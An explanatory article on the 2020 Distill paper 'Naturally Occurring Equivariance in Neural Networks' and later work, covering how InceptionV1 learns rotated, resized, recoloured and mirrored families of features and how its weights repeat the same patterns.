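# "Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks" (Olah et al., 2020)

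## What the article studied and what it means by equivariance

A neural network that learns to classify photographs tends to learn many versions of the same visual detector, which differ in rotation, size, hue or mirror reflection. The connections repeat too. For example, when one detector is a rotated version of another, the weights that produce it are a rotated version of the other's weights. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah et al., 2020) describes both patterns in the image classifier InceptionV1. "Naturally occurring" distinguishes these symmetries from those that engineers build into a network.

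Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Chelsea Voss, Ludwig Schubert and Gabriel Goh, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, published the article in the online journal Distill on 8 December 2020. It is short and consists largely of annotated pictures. Olah selected the examples and wrote the text, but the group had found the examples over many separate investigations. Nearly all the examples come from InceptionV1, though the group reports seeing at least some equivariance in every model trained on natural images that it had studied.

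### The Circuits thread and InceptionV1

The article was the fourth in Distill's Circuits thread, a series of short papers with invited commentary that began in March 2020. The contributors wanted to go through a single network neuron by neuron, working out what each neuron responds to and how its connections produce that response. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls the thread the original project of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks. The equivariance article draws on the three earlier ones, which were an opening essay, a catalogue of the network's first five layers and a close study of its curve detectors.

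Szegedy and colleagues introduced InceptionV1, under the name GoogLeNet, in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). It has 22 layers with learned weights and about 10,000 neurons, of which 1,056 are in the first five layers. Olah and his colleagues call these five layers "early vision" and understood them best. In slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision.

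InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each convolutional layer applies a set of small filters at every position of its input and records how strongly each filter responds there. The fifth layer, mixed3b, produces a grid of 28 by 28 positions with 480 numbers, called activations, at each. In the Circuits articles, one filter applied across the whole grid counts as one neuron, so mixed3b has 480 neurons even though it produces more than 376,000 activations. To compute each activation, the network multiplies activations from the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero, which is called rectification. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Because a filter covers a small neighbourhood, the link between two neurons is usually a small grid of weights, such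 as five by five, with one weight for each relative position.

In the thread, a feature is the property of an image that a neuron or a combination of neurons responds to, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. "Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks" uses two methods to find out what a neuron responds to. One is to look at the photographs that activate the neuron most. The other is feature visualization, which adjusts an artificial image step by step until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. The resulting images stand in for the neurons in diagrams, much as variable names do in a computer program.

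### Equivariance, invariance and groups

A function is equivariant if transforming its input and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function first and then transforming the output. In symbols,

f(g·x) = g·f(x),

where x is the input, g the transformation and f the function, which here is the part of the network that leads from the image to some layer. Geometry has simple examples. Slide a triangle across the page and its centre slides with it, so the centre is equivariant. The triangle's area stays the same, so the area is invariant. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the output does not change at all: f(g·x) = f(x).

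The formula uses g for two different operations. On the left it acts on pixels, and on the right it acts on activations. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) therefore gives them separate symbols and writes f(ρ_x(g)x) = ρ_y(g)f(x). The two operations need not resemble each other, but they must combine in the same way, as *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) explains. If two transformations of the image combine to make a third, their counterparts among the activations must combine to make the counterpart of the third.

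The definition uses groups because of that requirement. A group is a set of transformations in which applying any two in succession gives another member of the set, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Shifts of an image by whole numbers of pixels form a group, since two shifts combine into another shift, and an equal shift in the opposite direction restores the original.

Cohen and Welling argue that equivariance is more useful than invariance inside a network, even though a classifier should label a dog the same way wherever it stands in the picture. If the detectors for eyes and mouths gave the same output wherever those features were, no later layer could distinguish a face from a jumble of its parts.

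### Two cases: shifted images and rotated curves

Olah and colleagues begin with translation, the standard example. Shift the image, and the activations in a convolutional network shift with it. The reason takes one line of algebra. Let I(q) be the brightness of the image at position q, and let w be a filter. The filter's response at position p is

r(p) = Σ_q I(q) w(q − p).

Shifting the image by t replaces I(q) with I(q − t). Renaming the summation variable turns the new response into Σ_q I(q) w(q − (p − t)), which is r(p − t), the old response moved by t. This is true for any weights w, so the property holds before training as well as after. It fails at the edges of the image and becomes approximate where a network downsamples. InceptionV1 takes images 224 pixels wide, and its mixed3b layer is 28 positions wide, so a shift of eight pixels moves the activations by one position, but a shift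 of three pixels doesn't correspond to a whole number of positions.

Convolution does not guarantee equivariance to rotation. Cohen and Welling show that applying a filter to a rotated image gives the same output, up to a rotation, as applying an oppositely rotated filter to the original image. So a single filter's output is not equivariant in general. But they note that if an ordinary convolutional network happens to learn rotated copies of the same filter, the outputs together are equivariant. Four years later, Olah and colleagues reported such copies for curves.

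Mixed3b contains ten neurons that respond to curved lines, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues treat them as a family under the group Z₁₀, the ten rotations by multiples of 36 degrees. Here f takes a position in the image and returns a list of ten activations, one for each curve detector. On the image, g is a rotation about that position, and on the list it is a reordering of the entries. Suppose that a picture contains a curve at slightly more than 72 degrees. With invented numbers, and with each column standing for the detector that fires most at that orientation, the activations might be these:

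| Image turned by | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° | 216° | 252° | 288° | 324° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 36° | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 252° | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |

Turning the image by 36 degrees moves the pattern one place to the right. Turning it by 252 degrees, or seven steps, moves the pattern seven places, and entries that pass the end wrap round to the front. After ten steps, the pattern is back where it started. So one can predict the activations for the turned image from those for the original, without running the network again. Every row adds up to 14, so a neuron in the next layer that gave all ten detectors the same weight would be invariant to these rotations.

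The even spacing is an idealisation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) measured how each of the ten neurons responds as a curve turns. Each neuron fires most at one orientation and gradually less on either side of it. Together the ten span the circle, but with two large angular gaps and some smaller ones, so rotating a curve by 36 degrees moves the pattern of responses by roughly one place. Rotating an image also introduces error, because only quarter turns map a square pixel grid onto itself and any other angle requires interpolation. Olah and colleagues claim only that the family satisfies the definition "at least approximately".

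### Where the article's usage is looser than the definition

Some families in the article fit the definition less well than the curves do. In some, a member is missing where the pattern predicts one, which the article calls a "hole". Strictly speaking, a hole breaks the equivariance, because some rotation would have to move an activation to a neuron that does not exist. The gaps among the curve detectors are a mild case, and neurons that respond to curves at two quite different orientations partly cover them. Gorton later trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and found more curve detectors in several of the gaps. A family with holes among its neurons can therefore be more complete among its features.

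Other families involve transformations that do not form a group. The article does not specify which, but changes of size are probably among them. A network has circle detectors for a limited range of sizes, and unlike orientations, sizes do not return to where they started, so there is no next detector when the largest circle is enlarged. Shrinking an image also destroys detail that enlarging it cannot restore. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, classifies image transformations in a similar way. Changes of hue form a group because they go round a circle. Blurs form only a semigroup, because two blurs combine into a stronger blur but a blur cannot be undone. Changes of saturation form a monoid, which also need not contain inverses, and they stop at a maximum where colours that used to differ become the same.

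The loosest cases Olah and colleagues include are detectors for short-snouted and long-snouted dog heads, and pairs in which one neuron responds to humans as the other does to dogs. No standard operation on pixels turns a short-snouted dog into a long-snouted one, or a dog into a human, so there is no g to put into the formula and no direct way to check it. They acknowledge that this isn't equivariance in the classical sense, but include it because it seems to them essentially the same thing. That judgement rests on resemblance, so it deserves less confidence than the claim about curves, which anyone can test by rotating a picture.

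### Equivariance without transformed copies

The article also uses the term more narrowly than the definition in one respect. A network can be equivariant without containing any transformed copies of neurons, as Olah et al. note. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) had worked with the more general idea in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They call a representation φ equivariant to g if there is a map M_g, the same for every image, such that φ(gx) ≈ M_gφ(x). If φ loses no information, such a map always exists, because one can recover the image from its representation, transform it and encode it again. Every lossless representation would therefore count as equivariant if M_g only had to exist, so Lenc and Vedaldi also require it to be simple, for example linear. Reordering a list of neurons is a very simple linear map, but there are many others.

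A single filter can be equivariant without a rotated copy of itself. The Sobel-X filter measures how brightness changes from left to right, so its output changes sign when the image turns by 180 degrees. Schlesinger and colleagues applied it to all 65,536 four-by-four images with two brightness levels and compared the outputs before and after rotation. Their score equals 1 when each output completely determines the other. It was 1 for half turns and about 0.2 for quarter turns, so the filter is equivariant to half turns. In a network like InceptionV1, rectification would remove the negative outputs, and keeping the equivariance would also require the sign-reversed filter, which is a rotated copy of the original.

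Hue offers a less artificial example. Sun took several pretrained vision networks, moved the colour of an object once round the colour wheel and tracked the activations. Between 84% and 88% of their variation lay in components that complete one or two cycles per turn of the wheel, in planes that were nearly the same for objects of different shapes. A change of hue therefore acts roughly as a rotation in activation space, and many neurons can take part without any being a recoloured version of another. A ring of recoloured copies would also produce such rotations, because a cyclic reordering is a set of plane rotations in different coordinates, so finding rotations doesn't show that a network contains such a ring. Untrained networks scored higher than trained ones on the same measure (0.976 against 0.868), and Sun concludes that much of the structure comes from the input and the architecture.

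A search for neurons that look alike will therefore miss some of the equivariance in a network. Schlesinger and colleagues stress that, for hidden layers, we usually do not know in advance how the activations will transform.

### Motif and structural phenomenon

Olah and colleagues also describe equivariance in two other ways, one on a small scale and one on a large scale. On the small scale, it is a circuit motif, a pattern that recurs across many circuits regardless of their particular features. Cammarata brought in the idea of motifs from systems biology. A typical motif there is a protein that inhibits the gene that produces it, which *Network hypermotifs in biological systems* reports is very common among the repressor proteins of the bacterium *E. coli*. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), the thread's opening essay, had already used the term "equivariant circuit" when discussing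 curves and had listed equivariance among several motifs. Biologists hope that understanding a motif once will help wherever it recurs, and the Circuits researchers hope for the same.

The article borrows the term "motif" from biology, where it carries a statistical condition. Stone, Simberloff and Artzy-Randrup (2019), in *Network motifs and their origins*, define a motif as a pattern of connections that appears significantly more often than in comparable randomised networks. The Circuits work included no such comparison for equivariance, so "motif" in the article means a pattern that experienced observers kept seeing. According to Olah's slides from 2020, part of the difficulty was that the traditional methods rely on very sparse networks, and it was an open question whether anything analogous exists for artificial ones.

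The article calls equivariance, viewed on a large scale, a "structural phenomenon". *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) explains the phrase through an analogy with anatomy, in which most of the thread had traced tiny veins and a few articles looked for organs. It counts equivariance as one of three such larger structures, along with branch specialization and weight banding. Branch specialization is the tendency of related neurons to gather in one branch where a layer splits into parallel branches. In layer mixed3b, for example, all 30 curve-related neurons are in one branch of 96 neurons. Weight banding is a uniform spatial pattern in the weights of the last layer, which *Weight Banding* (2021) describes as striking enough that its discoverers first took it for a bug. Equivariance counts as a large-scale structure because each type of it has its own distribution across the network.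 In InceptionV1, rotated families are especially common in the early layers, but in the middle layers they are less prominent and horizontally mirrored pairs are frequent.

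## The families of transformed features and the evidence for them

Olah and colleagues found several families in InceptionV1, including curve detectors, and sorted them by the transformation that turns one member into another. For most families, the evidence consists of feature visualizations placed side by side, but a long series of experiments supports the curve detectors in mixed3b.

### Rotation, size and hue

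Among the rotated families, edge detectors appear in conv2d1, line detectors in conv2d2, and high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and a smoother area on the other, in mixed3a. The features differ in how far they must rotate before they look the same again. The angle is 360 degrees for a curve, and also for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, since half a turn swaps the two sides. It is 180 degrees for a line, or for an edge if it doesn't matter which side is darker, and 90 degrees for hatch textures. With members 36 degrees apart, a complete family of curve detectors would have ten neurons and a complete family of line detectors only five. The line family is invariant to half turns and equivariant to smaller ones.

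Copies that differ in size usually occur in different layers. For instance, mixed3a contains a small circle detector, and a later layer, mixed4a, contains a large one. Neurons in later layers receive input from a larger patch of the image, so they can detect larger circles. Size is harder than rotation to fit into the formula f(g·x) = g·f(x) because enlarging a circle moves the activation to another layer, while rotating a curve only moves it between neurons in the same layer. To account for size, f has to include activations from several layers.

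The main example for hue is the colour centre-surround detector, which fires for one hue in the middle of its patch and the opposite hue around it. The pattern is round, so it looks the same when rotated. One neuron responds to green surrounded by purple, another to purple surrounded by green, and others to different pairs of opposite hues. Olah and colleagues found such neurons as late as the seventh or eighth layer.

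### When hue and orientation interact

Colour-contrast detectors, which are very common in early vision, fire for one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. They therefore vary in both hue and orientation, and the two are not independent. Write (h, θ) for the detector that responds to hue h on the side facing direction θ and to hue h + 180 on the side facing θ + 180, with hue and direction both in degrees round a circle. Now shift the hue by 180 degrees. The detector (h + 180, θ) responds to h + 180 on the side facing θ and to h + 360, which is simply h, on the other side. But (h, θ + 180) fits the same description, which gives the article's rule:

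(hue + 180, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180).

With four hues and four directions there are 16 labels. In this table, each letter stands for one detector:

| Hue | Facing 0° | Facing 90° | Facing 180° | Facing 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | A | B | C | D |
| 90° | E | F | G | H |
| 180° | C | D | A | B |
| 270° | G | H | E | F |

Every letter appears twice, so there are only eight detectors. The lower two rows repeat the upper two, shifted by half a turn. In general, m evenly spaced hues and n evenly spaced directions give mn/2 detectors when m and n are even. Each detector has two labels, and adding 180° to both the hue and the direction turns either label into the other. Centre-surround detectors have no such rule, because no rotation moves the centre of a pattern to the outside.

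### Mirror images and looser resemblances

In the middle layers, the catalogue includes mirrored pairs of detectors for dog snouts, for S-shaped curves and for a human beside an animal. Circular arcs do not need separate mirrored detectors, because the mirror image of an arc is an arc at another orientation, which a complete ring of curve detectors already covers. But rotating an S never produces its mirror image, so detecting both takes two neurons. Dog detectors plausibly come in reflected rather than rotated versions because dogs in the photographs face left about as often as right but rarely appear upside down.

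Besides the dog snouts and the pairs of human and dog detectors, the miscellaneous cases include differences in camera perspective, which Olah and colleagues saw in a model trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. Of these, perspective best fits the term "equivariance", because moving a camera is a definite transformation that one can undo and combine with others. A single photograph doesn't contain everything visible from a new viewpoint, but one could render a three-dimensional scene from several viewpoints and check whether the activation passes from one neuron to another as predicted. A computer model of a dog's head would allow a similar test for snout length, although snouts cannot lengthen indefinitely, so the changes would not form a group.

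This test can't be run on the human and dog features because there is no transformation g to apply. It would be safer to call these features analogous than equivariant, because calling them equivariant means predicting how a network will respond to a transformed image.

### How the curve detectors were tested

The prediction is easy to check for rotation, by rotating images that make one neuron fire and seeing whether the other neurons fire when they should. *Curve Detectors* did this with natural images for all ten curve detectors in mixed3b and plotted the responses as a joint tuning curve. As the image rotates, one neuron stops firing and another starts. Ten unrelated detectors that only looked alike in feature visualizations would be unlikely to fire in such an orderly sequence.

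Photographs contain much besides curves, however. Many of the images that most strongly activate neuron 379, which Cammarata and his colleagues examined most closely, show clocks. The researchers therefore also drew artificial curves, varying the orientation and radius. These produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average over the dataset. As expected, tight curves activated a neuron over a wider range of orientations than flatter ones did, because a tight curve contains more directions and a full circle contains them all. Colour and brightness had little effect on the responses.

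The neurons also respond somewhat to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations, so they might detect any shape with the right orientation. To check, the researchers drew angles and rounded them off in stages until they became curves. The strongest response increased at every stage, so roundness matters as well as orientation.

The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so the ten neurons are rotated copies in their broad pattern of response but not in every detail. Some of the evidence covers only neuron 379, for which Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. When the group weighted images by how often and how strongly they activated the neuron, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its average output. They attribute the rest to labelling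 errors, including curves too subtle to notice, and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four successive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a, and the cleanest are in mixed3b. In conv2d2 and mixed3a, curve neurons also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, which *Curve Detectors* calls "echoes". In mixed4a, one apparent curve detector actually responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The best-tested family, the curve neurons in mixed3b, is therefore unusually clean, and its results may not hold for the other families in the catalogue.

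Testing features with drawn curves carries over to other networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses the method on vision transformers, which split an image into patches instead of sliding filters across it. For each feature, it plots the largest response at each angle. This shows which orientations the feature covers, but not whether its response also depends on curvature.

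### Gaps, double curves and superposition

*Curve Detectors* calls the neurons that partly cover the gaps in the ring "double curve detectors." Each responds to two orientations, and its activation alone does not show which one is present. A later layer could distinguish them by also using the activations of other neurons. This would be an example of superposition, in which a network uses combinations of neurons to represent more features than it has neurons.

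Superposition can represent more features than there are neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons. It can represent four features if each has its own neuron, or six if each activates a different pair. However, features that occur together can be confused with other features. If one feature activates neurons A and B while another activates C and D, all four neurons are active, but the features AC and BD would together produce the same result. Superposition therefore works best when each feature is rare.

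A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from such mixtures. It approximates the list of activations x at one position in the image as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is a pattern of activation across the neurons, and fᵢ(x) is a number, never negative, for how strongly feature i is present. The dictionary contains more patterns than there are neurons. Training reduces the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total size of the fᵢ, so that only a few features are active at once.

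Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on each of InceptionV1's first five layers, using billions of activations from ImageNet photographs. For mixed3b, Gorton used only the branch that contains the curve neurons and trained eight times as many features as neurons. Gorton then repeated the test with drawn curves, which revealed new curve detectors in the gaps and features that closely matched the known neurons.

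One double curve neuron split mainly into three features: a curve detector for each of its two orientations, and another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was a failure of the method, and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty. The maximum activation of the double curve feature fell, while those of the two single curve features rose. This supports the superposition explanation, but it also means that the result depends on the size of the penalty the researcher chooses.

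These findings weaken the case for using the neuron as the unit of the catalogue, because a family can have members that are not single neurons. The neuron is still not an arbitrary unit, since rectification acts on each neuron separately and the network's weights connect neurons. Gorton describes the work as a very early report. It gives examples but does not systematically count how many features fill gaps or how often double neurons split cleanly, and it does not look for the missing members of other families.

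### Finding families automatically

People compiled the original catalogue by looking through neurons. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automated the search for families of features related by rotation and reflection.

Gorton first makes 32 versions of a photograph (16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, and a mirror image of each) and runs them through InceptionV1. Gorton then picks a point away from the photograph's border, finds the same point in every version and records the mixed3b activations there. Joining the 32 lists of activations end to end gives one long list with 32 blocks.

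A standard sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, whereas a group crosscoder takes only the block for the untransformed photograph and predicts all 32 blocks. Each feature in its dictionary therefore has 32 blocks, which describe how the layer responds as a picture containing that feature is rotated and flipped. For a curve feature, the first block would hold the layer's response to the curve in its original orientation, and the next fifteen would hold its responses to the same curve at successive orientations.

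Now suppose that another feature detects the same curve turned by 45 degrees, or two steps. Its blocks will be the same ones, moved along by two places. To find such relations, Gorton compares each pair of features under all 32 reorderings and keeps the best match:

Sᵢⱼ = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g(dⱼ)).

Here dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' long lists, g reorders the blocks, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions. A rotation shifts the blocks within each half of the list. A reflection swaps the halves and reverses the order of the rotations. A score near 1 means some rotation or reflection turns one feature into the other.

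Gorton then mapped the features with UMAP, a method meant to place similar items close together. The clusters largely correspond to families that researchers had already proposed for mixed3b. One cluster, made up of divots and corners, changes gradually from rounded to angular shapes. A standard sparse autoencoder trained on the whole layer gave less distinct clusters. But its map used plain cosine similarity, without the search over transformations, so the difference between the two maps may be partly due to the similarity measure as well as the dictionary.

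Comparing the blocks within a single feature reveals the feature's own symmetry. The blocks of a curve feature match again only after a 360-degree rotation, while those of a line feature also match after 180 degrees. The method therefore distinguishes these two kinds of families without anyone labeling the features first.

The published results cover one layer of one network. They consist of maps and a few examples, with no score for how well the clusters agree with the earlier families. The researcher must also choose the transformations in advance, so a group crosscoder for rotations could not discover that a network treats short and long snouts alike. Gorton suggests adding hue and scale. Hue would fit the same scheme, but scale would not, because repeatedly enlarging an image never returns it to its original size.

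Equivariant sparse autoencoders build the symmetry into the dictionary. They are designed to give every rotated version of an image the same feature activations, and use those activations to reconstruct the network's activations for one standard orientation. A matrix learned from the network then converts that reconstruction to the image's orientation, so the autoencoder can adapt to how the network responds to rotation. On artificial data with known features, this design recovers the features better than standard autoencoders do, even though it reconstructs the activations less accurately. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right families. The tests used images of simple shapes, galaxies and blood cells, so they are not direct evidence about InceptionV1.

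### One curve feature or many?

A standard sparse autoencoder always returns a list of separate features, even if the network represents orientation as one continuous quantity. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders on points from a circle. Autoencoders with more features (4, 8, then 24) divided the circle into shorter arcs and had slightly lower training loss. If the activations for curves lie on a similar loop, an autoencoder with more features could yield more curve detectors without any change in the network.

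There is also contrary evidence. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as features do when they vary in strength, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra features at about two per dimension, or four for a circle in a plane. Michaud and colleagues consider this the more realistic case. They also trained an autoencoder with 7,680 features on mixed3b and found that a meaningful fraction of them had a nearly identical neighbour. Dividing a loop finely would produce such neighbours, but so would duplicating features, which the training penalty barely discourages, and they leave open which explanation is right. The doubt concerns the number of curve features more than the gaps, because features that respond to orientations where no neuron does still show that mixed3b carries information about those orientations.

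*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) avoids counting the features in a family by letting one feature occupy a block of several dimensions. In InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for curves at every orientation and reconstructed the whole range as one connected shape. The paper calls both the neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders a "fractured view" of that shape. If so, the ten neurons sample a continuous loop, and rotating the image moves the activations along it. A gap between two neurons would then come from the sampling rather than from a missing member of the family.

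Inside the block, *Structuring Sparsity* also found a component that completes two cycles while the curve turns once. Since cos 2(θ + 180°) = cos 2θ, a neuron that depended only on this component would respond equally to a curve and to the same curve upside down. The paper gives this as the reason some families of curve neurons repeat after 180 degrees. A mixture of components could also explain the echoes in conv2d2 and mixed3a. For example, the function cos θ + 2 cos 2θ has a main peak of 3 at 0 degrees and a smaller one of 1 at 180 degrees.

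## How the weights repeat one pattern, and what that saves in interpretation

Olah and colleagues think the symmetry among InceptionV1's neurons reflects a deeper symmetry in the weights that connect them. They sort the circuits by whether the features on each side are invariant or equivariant. The simplest circuits build a family of rotated features from invariant ones. Others build invariant features from a rotated family, and the hardest to interpret connect one rotated family to another.

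### Invariant to equivariant: high-low frequency detectors

Mixed3a has fifteen high-low frequency detectors, which often fire where a sharp, textured object stands against a blurred background. The Circuits researchers had not expected this family, unlike curve detectors, which biologists had already found in animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), the next article in the thread, tested the neurons on drawn patterns, varying the direction of the texture change and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron fired for a limited range of directions, and together they covered all directions.

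The weights suggest that the direction comes from how mixed3a spatially arranges its inputs from plain detectors for fine and coarse texture in the previous layer, conv2d2. The alternative is that conv2d2 already contains directional detectors for changes in texture, which mixed3a only refines. Most of the conv2d2 neurons connected to neuron 110, for example, either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the opposite. One of these groups responds to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, and the same two groups connect to every detector in the family.

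To check that the groups were real, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers by a few simpler parts. Write w(a→b, u) for the weight from neuron a to detector b when a lies at offset u from b's position. The factorization approximates all these weights as

w(a→b, u) ≈ h(a) s_b(u) + l(a) t_b(u).

The nonnegative numbers h(a) and l(a) give neuron a's share in a high-frequency factor and a low-frequency factor, and they are the same for all the detectors. Only the spatial maps s_b and t_b, which can be positive or negative, differ between detectors. On drawn textures of a single frequency, the two factors responded to the frequency and varied little with orientation, so the inputs to this circuit are nearly invariant.

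The two maps are nearly opposite, so where fine texture excites a detector, coarse texture inhibits it. Each detector therefore computes roughly the difference between fine and coarse texture, weighted by s_b. According to the article, the columns of weights follow a 1-2-1 pattern like that of the Sobel filter, so one can think of the detector as a Sobel filter that measures changes in texture instead of brightness.

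From one detector to the next, the maps rotate. A short calculation explains why this rotates the feature. Let F be the activation of an invariant factor, s the map of one detector and R a rotation. Give a second detector the rotated map s(R⁻¹u), and rotate the image about position p. The factor's activation at p + u is now the one that used to be at p + R⁻¹u, so the second detector receives

Σ_u s(R⁻¹u) F(p + R⁻¹u) = Σ_v s(v) F(p + v),

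which is what the first detector received from the original image. The equality is exact for quarter turns and approximate at other angles.

Part of this neatness may come from the architecture. Between conv2d2 and mixed3a, InceptionV1 passes the activations through a small number of intermediate channels, which already resembles a factorization. However, the researchers recovered similar factors in networks without such a bottleneck. InceptionV1 also has exceptions, such as neuron 181 in conv2d2, which responds to contrasts between textures and so has a spatial structure of its own. If detector 70 in mixed3a used that structure, the weights between them should form a positive stripe down the middle, but they follow the pattern for high-frequency inputs instead. The factorization describes what this neuron contributes to the detector, but not everything the neuron responds to.

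Similar families occur in other convolutional networks, at similar relative depths (the index of the layer divided by the number of layers):

| Network | Layer with high-low frequency detectors | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% |

Each network has a family of neurons that covers all directions, although the exact orientations vary. Factorizing the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 again gave one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor with nearly opposite maps. There is less evidence for networks trained on different data. In a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places, the researchers found only candidate detectors for three directions.

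The next layer again discards some of the information about direction. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest overall connections to the high-low frequency detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. Neuron 345, which detects vertical boundaries, is excited by a change in texture across a vertical line, whichever side is finer. Detecting an object's boundary depends on where the texture changes, but usually not on which side is finer.

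### Equivariant to invariant: contrasts, circles and dog heads

Complete invariance to rotation requires combining detectors for every orientation. For example, a neuron might respond to green surrounded by purple. To the right of the green centre, the boundary has green on its left and purple on its right. Above the centre, it has green below and purple above. The neuron can detect the pattern if each green-purple contrast detector excites it from the side where that contrast should appear. A detector for purple surrounded by green needs the same contrasts on the opposite sides.

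The weights in this circuit are the transpose of those in the high-low frequency circuit, with inputs and outputs swapped. Many rotated detectors feed one neuron, and the weight map rotates with the input, whereas in the high-low frequency circuit one factor feeds many rotated detectors and the map rotates with the output. Rotating the image moves each activation to another contrast detector and another position, where the weight is the same as before. The neuron's total input therefore stays the same, as long as the ring of contrast detectors is complete and evenly spaced.

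InceptionV1 sometimes creates a family of rotated detectors and partly merges them in the next step. For example, it combines a factor for colour with one for black and white to make detectors for colour on one side and black and white on the other. It then combines these into detectors for a black-and-white centre with a coloured surround, or the reverse.

The same family can also produce different invariant features, depending on how its members are turned relative to the centre. Very early line-like detectors excite a small circle detector where their lines run at right angles to the radius, and a detector for lines that diverge from a point where their lines run along the radius. Curves that bend round the centre produce a circle detector, while curves that face away from it produce what the Circuits group calls an evolute detector. Curves feed circle detectors at different sizes, with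 small curves in conv2d2 feeding a small circle detector in mixed3a and larger curves in mixed3b feeding a large one in mixed4a.

For mirror images, the weights flip instead of rotating. Two neurons respond to a human beside an animal, one with the human on the left and the other with the human on the right. Human detectors excite each neuron on its human side and inhibit it on the opposite side, while detectors mainly for dogs do the reverse. The circuit builds this mirrored pair from features that are not themselves mirrored. Another circuit uses mirrored weights to combine detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads into a detector for heads facing either way. When the Circuits researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right, which is some evidence that it relies on such oriented detectors.

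### Equivariant to equivariant: hues, curves and lines

When the features at both ends of a connection transform, the weight depends on the relation between them. Hue is the easiest case because colour centre-surround detectors are round, so one can ignore spatial rotation. Olah and colleagues compared these detectors in two successive layers. The earlier detector for the same hue excites a later detector, those for slightly different hues inhibit it, and those for very different hues have almost no effect. If h is the earlier detector's hue and h′ is the later one's, the weight is approximately k(h′ − h), a function of the step round the colour wheel from h to h′. With six evenly spaced hues in each layer, 36 connections would reduce to six values of k, or four if equal steps in either direction had the same effect.

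In early layers, very different hues inhibit each other. Later layers mostly receive signals in which those hues are already distinct, and there similar hues inhibit each other instead.

Curves add the rotation of the weights themselves. Take four early and four late curve detectors, facing 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. There are 16 pairs, each with its own small grid of weights. Let A be the template for an early curve with the same orientation as the late one, and let B, C and D be the templates for early curves turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees relative to it. If the symmetry were exact, the 16 grids would be these, where "B, 90°" means template B rotated by 90 degrees:

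| | Late curve 0° | Late curve 90° | Late curve 180° | Late curve 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early curve 0° | A, 0° | D, 90° | C, 180° | B, 270° |
| Early curve 90° | B, 0° | A, 90° | D, 180° | C, 270° |
| Early curve 180° | C, 0° | B, 90° | A, 180° | D, 270° |
| Early curve 270° | D, 0° | C, 90° | B, 180° | A, 270° |

The first column contains all four templates, and every other column repeats them in a different order, rotated by the orientation of the late curve. If each grid has 25 weights, this repetition reduces 400 numbers to 100. In general, two matching rings of n detectors have n² grids but only n templates. Mirror symmetry would save a little more. Reflecting an arc about its own axis leaves that arc unchanged but swaps the arcs turned 90 and 270 degrees from it, so D would be the mirror image of B.

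Each template also makes sense on its own. In A, the early curve excites the late one along its tangent, so short pieces of curve combine into a longer one. In C, the early curve faces the opposite way and inhibits the late one along the same tangent. This may help explain why the weak responses to opposite curves in mixed3a disappear by mixed3b.

The connection from colour contrasts to lines involves both rotation and changes of hue. Colour changes across the line excite a horizontal line detector, whatever the hues, and colour changes along the line inhibit it. A vertical line detector has the same weights rotated by 90 degrees. The circuit is therefore equivariant to rotation but invariant to hue. Four hues and four directions produce eight contrast detectors, so connecting them to two line detectors again takes 16 grids of weights. Ideally, these reduce to two templates, one for contrasts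 across the line and one for contrasts along it. It does not matter which colour is on which side, because swapping the sides only shifts the hue, and the weights do not depend on hue.

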